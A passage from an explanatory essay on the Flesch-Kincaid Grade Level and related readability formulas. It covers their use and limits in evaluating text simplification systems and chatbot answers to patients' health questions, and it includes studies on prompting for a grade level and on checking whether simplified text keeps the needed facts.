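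### Reporting FKGL beside other scores

Researchers who use FKGL seldom rely on it alone. *Simplify-This* (2026), a comparison of language models, describes it as a complementary metric. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) cites surveys that recommend combining several measures because no single one captures the quality of a simplification. On this view, FKGL is acceptable even though it does not measure meaning or grammar, because another score should fall when the text gets worse.

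Tanprasert and Kauchak's numbers support this defence when the damage is severe. With a stray period and a missing long word in every sentence, Dress-Ls had a BLEU of 0.171, well below EncDecA's unedited score of 0.212. BLEU also exposed a problem with Hybrid, which had the best FKGL before any edits but the worst BLEU, at 0.108.

The defence is much weaker against small amounts of damage. With stray periods in a fifth of its sentences, Dress-Ls would have an FKGL of 4.06 and still narrowly beat Dress on BLEU, 0.229 to 0.227. A reader of the results table would see only the 0.229, with no undamaged score for comparison. Even a visible drop in BLEU would be hard to interpret, since careful human sentence splitting lowered BLEU by more than 20 points in Sulem and colleagues' test.

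FKGL can still help detect a system that copies its input, which can get a high BLEU but will have the same FKGL as the original. Calculated from the published counts, the FKGL was 9.3 for the original sentences and 8.7 for PBMT-R's output, so the system made little difference to the features that FKGL measures. The average sentence length shows this more directly, falling only from 23.1 words to 22.9.

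### Reporting the counts instead

Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend dropping FKGL as an evaluation score and reporting the averages behind it, along with other statistics such as the percentage of sentences that a system splits. They cite a comparison of 30 measures in which the two averages agreed better with human judgments than FKGL did. Their own figures for the Newsela test set show what the counts can add:

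| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Sentences split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.1 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Human simplification | 12.7 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
| Dress-Ls | 14.4 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| Dress | 14.2 | 1.28 | 1.2 |
| EncDecA | 17.0 | 1.28 | 0.6 |
| Hybrid | 12.4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| PBMT-R | 22.9 | 1.30 | 1.3 |

Hybrid's sentences are about half as long as the originals, but it split none of them, so it must have shortened them by deleting words. That may explain its low BLEU. Its remaining words are nearly as long as those in the original. Hybrid has the best FKGL, but a developer couldn't learn any of this from that score alone.

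The counts would also reveal the stray periods. Adding them to 10 percent of the Dress-Ls sentences would raise its splitting rate from about 1 percent to about 11 percent, roughly six times the rate in the human simplifications. That would give the developer a reason to read some of the splits, though it wouldn't prove they were bad. The counts are useful for describing what a system does, but they would make poor targets because they are as easy to manipulate as FKGL.

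*Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) proposes a different remedy for systems that write for a particular reading level. It uses a trained model to estimate the output's reading level, then measures how far that is from the intended level. A text that is too simple then loses points too, whereas researchers who rank systems by FKGL usually treat a lower grade as better, however low it gets.

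### How common FKGL still is

FKGL remained common after the 2021 critique. It was the most popular readability measure in the 18 papers on plain language summaries that Cachola and colleagues surveyed, followed by Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall. Only four of the papers used a language model to judge readability. The survey left out papers written for competitions, because the organisers choose which measures are used.

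The organisers of the biomedical contest BioLaySumm also favoured readability formulas. They used FKGL and Dale-Chall when the contest began in 2023 and added Coleman-Liau in 2024. *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task* (2024) lists readability as one of three criteria, alongside relevance and factuality. An earlier contest in 2020, with eight participants, used human evaluation and simple word-based measures.

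*Overview of the BioLaySumm 2025 Shared Task* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains how entries were ranked. The organisers rescaled each score so that the best entry got 1 and the worst got 0. They averaged the scores within each criterion, then averaged the three criteria. In the main task, the readability criterion consisted of FKGL, Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and LENS, a score from a trained model. FKGL therefore counted for one-twelfth of the total, and the three formulas together counted for a quarter.

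The FKGL scores on that task's leaderboard ranged from 10.5 to 16.7, so lowering a system's FKGL by one grade added about 0.013 points to its score, out of 1. The entry with the lowest FKGL finished ninth because it did poorly on relevance and factuality, which suggests that the other criteria limited how much a team could gain by optimizing only for readability. Teams still had a reason to aim for low grades, and the winning team put FKGL targets in its model's instructions and considered this crucial to its success.

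BioLaySumm did not return to its usual venue, the BioNLP workshop, in 2026. The January version of the workshop's call for papers (BioNLP, *CFP*, 2026) lists four other competitions, and Elgaar's update, *BioNLP Workshop and Shared Tasks @ ACL 2026* (2026), doesn't include BioLaySumm either.

Another competition, SimpleText, asks teams to simplify medical abstracts. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 1* (Bakker, Vendeville and colleagues, 2025) lists its automatic measures as SARI, BLEU, compression and readability. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026), a participant's account of his entries, reports that the 2026 edition used SARI. In one entry, a language model wrote several versions of each sentence and a program chose among them, partly by how much they improved on the original's Flesch-Kincaid score.

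After the official score changed, systems benefited from optimising for different qualities. Condrey's best entry used a different selection rule, designed to approximate parts of SARI without a reference. The rule gave the most weight to keeping the original's words, and the entry had the highest SARI of any sentence-by-sentence system.

Research papers outside competitions also still use FKGL. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) evaluates a plain-language tool with BLEU, SARI and the Flesch formulas, and *Simplify-This* reports FKGL with SARI and a measure of similarity in meaning. *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (October 2026) uses FKGL for Estonian, although the formula's weights come from English text.

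## Grading chatbot answers to patients' questions

Medical researchers often use readability formulas to grade chatbots' answers to questions patients might ask, even when the chatbots weren't asked to simplify their answers. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026) reviews 140 such studies, published from 2023 to 2025 and covering 21 chatbots and 14 formulas. FKGL was the most common formula, followed by FRE. Most of the answers scored at a high school or early college level, above both the sixth-grade standard and the looser eighth-grade one.

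### How the usual study works

Researchers choose a condition and collect questions about it from search-engine data, social media, professional societies or their own clinical experience. They paste each question into one or more chatbots, usually in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones, and save the first reply. They run the replies through a calculator that applies several readability formulas, then compare the scores with the sixth-grade standard. Many teams also have clinicians rate the answers with a quality checklist.

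Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, compiled patient questions about primary aldosteronism, a condition in which the adrenal glands make too much of the hormone aldosterone, which raises blood pressure. They took 34 candidate questions from Google Trends data on searches related to "hyperaldosteronism". They dropped 3 unrelated ones and 14 duplicates or near-duplicates, then rewrote the remaining 17 as full questions, such as "What causes hyperaldosteronism?"

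On 27 July 2026 they put each question once to four chatbots: ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity. They asked no follow-up questions, so they had 68 answers. They removed bullets, numbering, links and citations and scored the rest with the Python library textstat. To meet their benchmark, a text needed a score below 6 on five grade-level formulas and an FRE of at least 80. These are the median scores:

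| Formula | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 14.1 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| SMOG | 13.3 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| Gunning Fog | 17.6 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Automated Readability Index | 14.3 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 16.2 |
| Coleman-Liau | 19.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| FRE (higher is easier) | 10.9 | 14.3 | 15.8 | 27.1 |

No median comes close to the benchmark, and none would meet an eighth-grade standard. The ranking of the chatbots is much less certain because ChatGPT's answers are the easiest of the four by SMOG and the Automated Readability Index but the hardest by FRE.

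We can again estimate average sentence and word length from FRE and FKGL. ChatGPT's medians imply about 9.5 words per sentence and 2.2 syllables per word, and Perplexity's about 15.4 and 1.9. At 2.2 syllables per word, a text with a period after every word would still have an FKGL of nearly 11, and at Perplexity's average it would have one of almost 8. None of the four chatbots could have reached a sixth-grade level by shortening sentences alone, because their words were too long.

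Two raters with medical backgrounds also scored the answers on four quality checklists. One covers authorship, sources, disclosures and dates, and ChatGPT and Gemini got a median of 0 out of 4 on it. On another, DISCERN, which is for information about treatment choices, the best median was only "fair". But 15 of the 17 questions weren't explicitly about treatment, and an answer that left treatment out got the lowest mark on the treatment items. None of the four checklists tests whether an answer's statements are true.

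### A chatbot that scored grade 31

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating readability of AI-generated pediatric dental education materials*, ran a similar study on children's teeth but kept all the chatbots' formatting, including headings and bullets, in the answers they scored. In February 2026, they asked six chatbots ten questions, such as whether cavities are contagious, and pasted the 60 answers into WebFX's readability calculator.

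DeepSeek-V3's answers averaged grade 7.5 on FKGL, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 31.1. With ordinary vocabulary, a grade of 31 requires sentences of about 70 words. The ten Claude answers also spanned 96 grades. Xiong and colleagues think the most plausible cause is list items without periods, a familiar problem.

The Coleman-Liau scores support that explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.9 grades above GPT-5 Mini on FKGL but only 1.2 grades above it on Coleman-Liau. Coleman-Liau subtracts a small amount for each sentence per 100 words. Missing periods can therefore raise a Coleman-Liau score by no more than the amount subtracted, which is about two grades for a text with 15-word sentences, whereas FKGL has no such limit.

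Xiong and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on difficulty. That is reasonable for the grades themselves, but the ranking could still be wrong, since layout may have inflated some chatbots' scores far more than others'. They report that the ranking was broadly consistent across the ten questions, but this could also happen if a chatbot formatted every answer as a list.

The formulas also don't measure how much a patient has to read. DeepSeek-V3's answers were the easiest to read on all six formulas, but they took 8,525 words for the ten questions, about three times as many as GPT-5 Mini's 2,796. A parent might reasonably prefer a 280-word answer at grade 11 to an 850-word answer at grade 7.5.

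### Thirty studies taken together

*Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies in which language models wrote new patient materials. The studies covered more than 30 conditions. Twenty-two used a single prompt, typically a request to write educational material about a disease, and the other eight used lists of 5 to 35 questions. Together, the 30 studies used 12 readability tools. None of the 23 studies that gave the number of evaluators involved patients.

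Because the studies were so varied, Li and colleagues didn't average their scores. They recorded the lowest and highest grade level for each condition or procedure, whichever chatbot and formula it came from. Three studies covered several procedures each, so there were 37 records:

| Reading level | Records at this level by lowest grade | Records at this level by highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6th grade | 3 | 0 |
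| 7th grade | 7 | 0 |
| 8th and 9th grade | 7 | 3 |
| 10th to 12th grade | 17 | 9 |
| College or above | 3 | 25 |

On the most favourable reading, 3 of the 37 records met the sixth-grade standard and 17 were at ninth grade or below. On the least favourable, 25 were at college level. A study of 50 common hand conditions appears in the top row of one column and the bottom row of the other. The review solidly supports the claim that chatbots rarely reach sixth grade unaided, but it doesn't show how far above that level their answers usually are.

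Li and colleagues put one study, on diabetes in pregnancy, at postgraduate level by both its lowest and highest grades, which is hard to reconcile with their summary of its main conclusion as "high readability". Confusion between scales on which high scores mean easy text and scales on which they mean hard text could explain the discrepancy.

### ChatGPT against Bard

DeTemple and Meine's (2025) meta-analysis, *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication*, pooled readability scores from 59 studies that compared ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 with Google's Bard or its successor, Gemini. When the chatbots wrote new text, ChatGPT's averaged 1.62 grades higher than Bard's or Gemini's on FKGL (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 2.15). It also averaged 10.4 points lower on FRE, where lower scores mean harder text.

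The studies varied so much that this average predicts little about any particular comparison. DeTemple and Meine estimated that 98 percent of the variation in the FKGL differences came from real differences between studies rather than chance. In some studies the result was reversed. For example, ChatGPT-4 averaged grade 5.8 and Bard 8.0 for cataract surgery.

Average FKGL scores ranged from 3.6 to 15.9 across all the studies, including a few in which the chatbots simplified existing text. In one eye-disease study, two sets of ChatGPT-4 texts averaged grades 8.1 and 3.6, presumably because the prompts differed. That gap is nearly three times the pooled difference between the two companies' chatbots, which suggests that the wording of the prompt can affect the score more than the choice of chatbot.

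DeTemple and Meine also found signs of publication bias. Smaller studies tended to report different results from larger ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing findings. Several of the studies seemed to come from the same research groups, so they may not be fully independent.

In seven studies that asked the chatbots to simplify existing text, ChatGPT's versions were 1.59 grades easier than Bard's on FKGL, the reverse of the result for spontaneous answers. The difference was barely significant, and there was no clear difference on FRE. Still, a hospital that chose Bard because its spontaneous answers scored as easier to read might have had the worse tool for rewriting its leaflets.

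### Models that patients no longer use

Most of these studies tested chatbots that their developers have since replaced. Li and colleagues published their review in November 2026, but its studies that gave dates collected their answers between October 2023 and May 2025. In the review of 140 studies, ChatGPT-4 appeared 94 times and ChatGPT-3.5 appeared 83 times. Even the studies from the summer of 2026 usually tested the default or free version of a chatbot. That makes sense for studying what patients see, but provides little evidence of what a company's best model can do.

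The delay matters more for rankings than for the overall grade level. In DeTemple and Meine's data, about two-thirds of the averages for new text from ChatGPT-4 lie between grades 11 and 15. Chen and colleagues' median for GPT-5.5 was 14.1. The studies covered different conditions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the figures don't suggest that newer models write more simply by default. Requesting a grade level can change the results greatly, but few of these studies did so.

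Rankings are harder to apply to newer models. In the review of 140 studies, two DeepSeek models produced the easiest text, and DeepSeek also did best in Li and colleagues' review and in the dental study. In July 2026, a newer DeepSeek model and ChatGPT-5.5 Instant had almost the same FKGL scores, 13.7 and 13.6, for their answers to questions about oesophageal cancer.

### From a high grade to a confused patient

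Researchers often conclude that patients will not understand chatbot answers because the answers score above a sixth-grade level. *Readability Metrics in Patient Education*, a 2024 review, notes that the medical literature has often assumed a link between readability and comprehension. *How Well Do "Dr. Google" and "Professor YouTube" Answer Health Questions*, a study of information about children's kidney transplants, states this assumption explicitly, explaining that a grade level of five means the average fifth-grader can understand the material.

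The scores of FKGL's own test passages are a reason for doubt, since the equation missed their measured difficulty by about two grades on average. Unavoidable medical names, such as the eight-syllable *hyperaldosteronism*, are another. Chen and colleagues point out that they raise the score even when the text explains them in plain language. Consider a short message to a patient:

> Your blood test shows that you may have primary aldosteronism. You will need a scan of your adrenal glands.

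Its FKGL is 5.5, so it passes, although few patients would know what the diagnosis means. A considerate doctor might insert this explanation:

> This means that the two small glands above your kidneys make too much of a hormone called aldosterone, which makes your body hold on to salt.

The message now scores 6.3 and fails. If the doctor replaces ", which" with a period and "It", the score drops to 4.8. The explanation is the same in both versions, and including it doesn't improve the score of either.

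Long names account for only part of the high scores in the aldosteronism study. If the chatbots used *hyperaldosteronism* five times in every 100 words, which is a lot, replacing it each time with a one-syllable word would lower FKGL by 4.1 grades. Perplexity's answers would still score above grade 9, and the other three chatbots' answers about 10 or higher. Other features of the prose, such as the remaining technical vocabulary, also raised the scores.

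The scores also measure each answer in isolation, as if it were a leaflet, but a patient using a chatbot can ask what a word means or request a shorter version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their quality checklists don't capture such follow-up. The formulas don't capture it either. However, a patient has to notice a misunderstanding before asking about it.

### The standard that people miss too

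The materials that doctors already hand out usually fail too, which makes a chatbot's failing grade less informative. DeTemple and Meine cite a study by Rooney and colleagues of 2,585 patient education materials that leading medical journals published from 1998 to 2018. Only 2.1 percent met the sixth-grade standard, and 8.2 percent met the eighth-grade standard.

Patient websites score little better. In *A retrospective multi-institutional assessment of breast radiology and pathology report readability*, 2 of 96 web pages on breast health scored at sixth grade or below, and the median FKGL was 8.9. *Assessing the Readability of Online Keloid Resources* scored 40 resources about keloids, a type of raised scar, and found an average grade of 9.5 across six formulas. The only two from government websites averaged sixth grade, so the standard can be met, at least for keloids.

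These pages score several grades below the chatbots' answers about aldosteronism and oesophageal cancer. Chatbots may write harder prose than people do, or hormone disorders and cancer may just be harder subjects. Finding out would require comparing chatbots' and people's writing on the same subject. Chen and colleagues didn't do this, and say they therefore can't tell whether the chatbots' answers were more complex than the topic required.

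Some of the studies in Li and colleagues' review compared chatbot answers with human-written text, with mixed results. Leaflets from a British surgical college were more readable than chatbot versions for three common operations, and a professional body's pages on ear, nose and throat conditions required a lower reading level than the chatbots' text. For monkeypox, ChatGPT's material was more readable than existing web pages, though the pages had better visuals and guidance.

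A pass mark also doesn't show how far a text is from passing. DeepSeek-V3's dental answers, at grade 7.5, and Gemini's aldosteronism answers, at grade 15.3, both fail a sixth-grade limit. The limit itself varies. Chen and colleagues required a score below 6, while Xiong and colleagues accepted a score of exactly 6.0. Australian guidance sets the limit at grade 8, according to *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality*.

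### Why researchers keep using the formulas

Readability formulas are as inexpensive and fast for medical researchers as for developers of simplification systems. Testing chatbot answers on patients requires recruitment, ethical approval and months of work, and the developer may change the chatbot in the meantime. The formulas also give the same text the same score every time, whereas human raters often disagree. In a study that simplified German patient materials, three reviewers with backgrounds in medical informatics agreed only 54.6 percent of the time on which statements were false or out of context.

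The sixth-grade standard also gives researchers an officially backed benchmark that medical readers recognise. A team that invented its own measure of clarity would have to defend it in every paper.

*Improving the Readability of Patient Education Materials in Physical Therapy* cites a 2003 survey of 19,000 US adults in which only 12 percent had "proficient" health literacy. It also links poor health literacy to more hospital and emergency care and less use of preventive services such as mammograms and vaccines. According to the 2026 review of 140 studies, a patient who has trouble reading the text may misread treatment instructions or miss a warning about who shouldn't take a drug.

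This evidence shows that many people have trouble with health information, which justifies simplifying it. It doesn't show that lowering a leaflet's FKGL from 9 to 6 would keep anyone out of hospital. People with poor health literacy tend to have less money and worse access to care, so the wording of their leaflets may explain only a small part of the difference.

A more modest defence of the formulas is that they can warn writers when text may be too hard. AHRQ takes this view in its guidance for writers of health care quality reports. It says that people usually read three to five grades below the highest grade they completed, so a typical high school graduate reads at a seventh- to ninth-grade level. It describes text at those grades as average in difficulty for consumers and text at tenth grade or above as difficult. A writer who gets a high score should then decide which of the long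 words and sentences readers are likely to find hard.

Used this way, the formulas support the main finding about aldosteronism. Answers that score 13 to 15 on FKGL deserve review whether the limit is grade 6, 8 or 9, even if the scores are off by two or three grades. The case against DeepSeek-V3's dental answers is much weaker, because many adults can read text at a grade level of 7.5.

The common readability formulas count much the same features, so using several adds less support to a warning about difficult text than researchers tend to assume. The kidney transplant study used seven because no validated tool exists for patient materials and because using several is supposed to make the results more valid. But if six formulas rate a text as difficult because it has long words, their scores still don't show whether patients know those words.

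### Objections from within medicine

Some of the criticism comes from the agencies that promote plain language. AHRQ says that a grade level by itself isn't a good way to judge a document's overall suitability, because it doesn't show whether the content is well organised or whether people can use it. The *Toolkit for Making Written Material Clear and Effective*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, went further and warned in its chapter on readability formulas (Part 7) that imposing a grade-level requirement could do harm. CMS rescinded the toolkit as guidance in March 2024, so critics can no longer cite it as current policy.

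Requiring a particular reading grade could cause harm. A writer who must get a leaflet about spironolactone down to grade 6 can improve the score by deleting the sentence about having potassium levels checked, which contains several long words. The patient will then know less about a drug that needs monitoring. Chen and colleagues recommend clinical review of simplified text for this reason. They also describe the sixth-grade level as a demanding target and caution against treating it as a pass-or-fail standard for a particular disease.

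*Who Reviews the Rewrite?* (Dave, 2026), a letter to *JMIR AI*, raises a related objection in response to the German simplification study, which measured improvement partly with FRE. Dave writes that medical text may become easier to read "without becoming safer to understand". He argues that scores like FRE describe words and sentences but can't show whether a patient has understood the information or can act on it.

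Dave also distinguishes between two situations that readability studies tend to merge. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft a leaflet can have an expert check it before publication, but a patient who pastes a confusing letter into a chatbot at home has no such check. Many of these studies recommend that experts review the text, which helps the hospital but not the patient. He wants researchers to say which situation they are studying, and to test whether readers understand the text, notice its errors, know what to do next and trust it to the right degree.

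Researchers in the field share this complaint. The review of 140 studies ends with a call for randomised trials of what users understand, remember and decide after reading chatbot answers. Li and colleagues want patients to help design and evaluate the materials.

### What PEMAT adds

Some studies use the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) alongside the formulas. It is a checklist that a professional fills in while reading the material. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* explains that the version for printed text has 17 items on understandability, or whether people of varied backgrounds can process and explain the key messages. Another seven items assess actionability, or whether readers can tell what to do.

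PEMAT's items cover features the formulas can't detect, such as defined medical terms, informative headings and actions broken into explicit steps. Raters skip items that don't apply, and the score is the percentage of the remaining items that the material satisfies. The message above would get credit on PEMAT for explaining aldosterone, regardless of how the doctor punctuated the explanation.

*Evaluating Online and Offline Health Information*, a plan for a review of PEMAT studies, uses a framework in which a reader has to get to the end of a text, form a coherent understanding of it, and then respond to it. Readability formulas address only the first step, while PEMAT's two scores are aimed at the second and third.

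The methods can give very different impressions of the same text. Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, put 30 questions to three chatbots in July 2026. A physician and a senior nurse, each with over ten years' experience with the disease, rated the 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them:

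| Chatbot | Mean FKGL | Median understandability (%) | Median actionability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | 13.6 | 80 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 13.7 | 85.5 | 67 |
| Doubao | 15.7 | 67 | 50 |

Overall, the answers averaged grade 14.3 on FKGL, far too hard by that measure alone, but their median PEMAT understandability score was 80 percent, which would make them generally understandable. Both methods ranked Doubao last. Across individual answers, though, PEMAT scores correlated weakly or not significantly with the formula scores, so neither method can replace the other.

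Li and colleagues found the same imbalance in their review. Most of the 18 records with PEMAT results scored well on understandability, but many scored poorly on actionability. The questions may partly explain this. Hang and colleagues' list includes "What is the peak age of onset for esophageal cancer?", which gives a chatbot little reason to recommend an action. A low actionability score is more worrying for their question about how to resume eating after surgery.

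Researchers usually require a PEMAT score of at least 70 percent, but *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring* notes that the tool's developers set this threshold and that it has no empirical basis. The ratings come from professionals, who may overestimate how clear a text is because they already know the subject. AHRQ recommends using PEMAT with a readability formula and then testing the material on some of the patients it is for.

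AHRQ also warns that a text can score well on PEMAT and still be wrong. Hang and colleagues' raters checked for errors separately and found crucial information missing from 8 of the 90 answers, factual inaccuracies in 6, fabricated or unsupported content in 5, and outdated medical advice in 2.

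## Asking a chatbot for text at a given grade level

Adding one sentence to the prompt can lower the FKGL of a chatbot's answer by several grades, so much of the gap between default answers and the sixth-grade standard depends on the prompt. The added sentence's effect on the content is harder to determine.

### Breast surgery guides with and without the request

Sriram, Bajaj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, collected 99 web pages using six search terms, such as "mastectomy" and "breast reconstruction". They also asked ChatGPT 4.0 for a patient education guide on each term, adding "Write the guide like I am in sixth grade" to half of the prompts. They ran each prompt five times, producing 30 standard guides and 30 simplified ones. Two reviewers rated all the pages and guides with DISCERN, a checklist for treatment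 information scored from 16 to 80.

| Material | Median FKGL | Median Coleman-Liau | Median DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 10.8 | 13.7 | 55.5 |
| Standard ChatGPT guides | 10.0 | 16.7 | 56.2 |
| Simplified ChatGPT guides | 5.8 | 11.1 | 53.5 |

The simplified guides met the sixth-grade standard on FKGL, which the team used for that test, but scored far above sixth grade on Coleman-Liau. All three DISCERN medians count as "good", and the differences between them weren't statistically significant (p = 0.083). Sriram and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT simplified the guides while maintaining their quality.

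Their results for the separate search terms suggest a small loss. The simplified guides had a lower median DISCERN score than the standard ones on all six terms. If the extra sentence made no difference, all six differences would fall in the same direction about once in 32 tries. But the overall drop was only 2.7 points, and DISCERN doesn't test whether statements are true.

Garcia Valencia, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated explanations in kidney transplantation*, did check accuracy, with a newer model. They had GPT-5.1 explain 100 transplant terms, then simplify the explanations for people who read at or below an eighth-grade level. The mean FKGL fell from 13.4 to 6.3. Two of the investigators, rating together, judged 97 of the original explanations and 96 of the simplified ones highly accurate. The team points out that defining single terms is easier than advising a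 patient on a complicated case.

### A seventh-grade request about retinal disease

Cohen, Tailor and colleagues (2026), in *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, asked three chatbots from early 2025 for two-paragraph leaflets on ten uncommon diseases of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They then repeated the request, specifying a seventh-grade reading level. Three retina specialists rated the leaflets for accuracy and completeness on scales from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the mean without the request, then with it:

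| Chatbot | FKGL | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (o1) | 13.7 → 9.1 | 4.70 → 4.60 | 4.15 → 4.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13.7 → 6.3 | 4.85 → 4.55 | 4.15 → 4.00 |
| Copilot | 13.3 → 9.7 | 4.30 → 4.10 | 3.95 → 3.80 |

(The study's text gives Copilot's second accuracy score as 4.20.)

Only Gemini reached a seventh-grade reading level. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the chatbots lowered the reading level without compromising accuracy, because none of the drops in accuracy was statistically significant. But all six averages fell, and with ten leaflets per chatbot in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest loss.

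The specialists' comments are more informative than the averages. They complained much less about jargon in the seventh-grade leaflets, and the omission they noted most often was long-term surveillance. Some of the original leaflets also lacked it, so simplification may not have caused the problem. The gap is still serious for a disease such as retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer that can return after treatment.

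When the specialists saw the three seventh-grade versions side by side, they chose ChatGPT's for patients 82 percent of the time and Gemini's 13 percent. They rarely chose the version from the only chatbot that met the target. The study didn't ask patients which version they preferred.

### Three ways to lower the grade

A chatbot can lower a text's FKGL by writing shorter sentences, using commoner words (which tend to be shorter), or including less content. Consider these instructions for a patient taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots:

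> Take one tablet daily to reduce the risk of developing blood clots, and contact the clinic immediately if you notice unexpected bleeding. Avoid ibuprofen while you are taking this medication, because the combination can increase the likelihood of internal bleeding.

The passage has 40 words, 75 syllables and two sentences, so its FKGL is 14.3. Here is the effect of each change on its own:

| Change | Result | FKGL |
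|---|---|---|
| Shorter sentences | Take one tablet daily. It reduces the risk of developing blood clots. Contact the clinic immediately if you notice unexpected bleeding. Avoid ibuprofen while you are taking this medication. The combination can increase the likelihood of internal bleeding. | 10.0 |
| Commoner words | Take one pill a day to lower your risk of blood clots, and call the clinic right away if you bleed for no clear reason. Do not take ibuprofen with this drug, because using both can make you more likely to bleed inside. | 7.6 |
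| Less content | Take one tablet daily to reduce the risk of blood clots. | 3.7 |

The first two changes have small drawbacks. Without "because", readers have to work out that the last sentence explains the one before it. "Bleed inside" is plainer than "internal bleeding", but patients may not connect the two if they later see the medical term on the package. The third change gives the lowest score of the three by removing both safety warnings.

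Removing them wasn't necessary. Using short sentences and common words together keeps all the instructions and brings the grade down to 2.3:

> Take one pill a day. It lowers your risk of blood clots. Call the clinic right away if you bleed for no clear reason. Do not take ibuprofen with this drug. Using both can make you more likely to bleed inside.

This version and the one without warnings both pass the sixth-grade standard, and their scores don't show which is safe to hand out. Even if a chatbot dropped the word "not" from the sentence about ibuprofen, the FKGL would still be 2.3.

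### Which changes the chatbots made

Average sentence and word lengths, again estimated from FRE and FKGL, show what changed when the three studies requested simpler text:

| Model and subject | Words per sentence | Syllables per word |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.0, breast surgery | 11 → 12 | 1.81 → 1.43 |
| GPT-5.1, transplant terms | 14 → 7 | 2.00 → 1.62 |
| ChatGPT (o1), retinal disease | 19 → 17 | 1.85 → 1.52 |
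| Gemini 2.0 Flash, retinal disease | 19 → 13 | 1.84 → 1.41 |
| Copilot, retinal disease | 19 → 17 | 1.83 → 1.58 |

All of the models used shorter words, which account for the whole improvement in the breast surgery guides. GPT-5.1 also halved the length of its sentences. ChatGPT and Copilot hardly shortened their sentences, which is partly why they missed the seventh-grade target for retinal disease.

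These averages don't show whether content was lost, but word counts can suggest it. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies in which language models rewrote existing materials. GPT-4 shortened the text in 15 of 19 analyses.

The most extreme cut in length came when Mendoza-Pinto, Munguía-Realpozo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in patient education*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite 12 rheumatology papers at a sixth-grade level. The average length fell from 3,517 words to 446, while the FKGL fell only from 15.1 to 10.5. Two of the researchers, who had also written the original papers, judged the results appropriate. Patients don't need most of a paper's statistical methods, so a short summary may be enough, but the word count doesn't show whether the model cut those methods or information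 patients need, such as side effects.

### RepQA's test for missing facts

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether easy-to-read answers still contain the needed facts. The benchmark has 533 questions with reference answers, drawn from 27 public health sources and reviewed by experts in nursing, public health and clinical communication. The questions, such as "How can I quit smoking?", ask for advice, facts, definitions or reasons.

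GPT-4.1 wrote a multiple-choice version of each question based on the reference answer. The model being tested then answered the original question in its own words, and GPT-4o-mini used that answer to choose among the options. If the answer left out the relevant fact, GPT-4o-mini should tend to choose wrongly. An early version of the test was too easy because GPT-4o-mini relied on its own knowledge, so the team had the questions rewritten until they depended on the supplied text.

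Qiu and colleagues gave the test to 25 models, asking each for an FKGL of 6 and no medical jargon. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen averaged below grade 6 on all four types of question, six averaged above it on all four, and the other four were mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged between 3.1 and 4.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 7.7 and 9.4. Qiu and colleagues write that models often overshot the requested complexity, but their table shows that most undershot it. Four models also undershot in a follow-up that asked for grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. Their text got harder as the target rose, but the shortfall grew too.

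Three models' answers to the advice questions show how little the grade reveals about content:

| Model | Mean FKGL | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.84 | 61.6 |
| o4-mini | 3.10 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.95 | 81.3 |

By this test, o4-mini's third-grade answers kept about as many of the needed facts as Claude's ninth-grade ones. Qwen's answers scored about the same as o4-mini's on FKGL but were much less useful to GPT-4o-mini.

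The effect of asking for grade 6 text varied by model. The request lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 85.5 to 69.8 percent on the advice questions, and the FKGL of its text fell from 7.9 to 3.6, well below the target. LLaMA 3.1 8B came closer to the target, with an FKGL of 5.2, and its accuracy barely changed. Prompting models to reason step by step before answering made their text harder to read without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

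The test has only one multiple-choice question for each answer, so an answer can pass while leaving out something else that matters. It also measures what a language model can extract from the text, which may be more than a patient can.

### Newer models and the wording of the request

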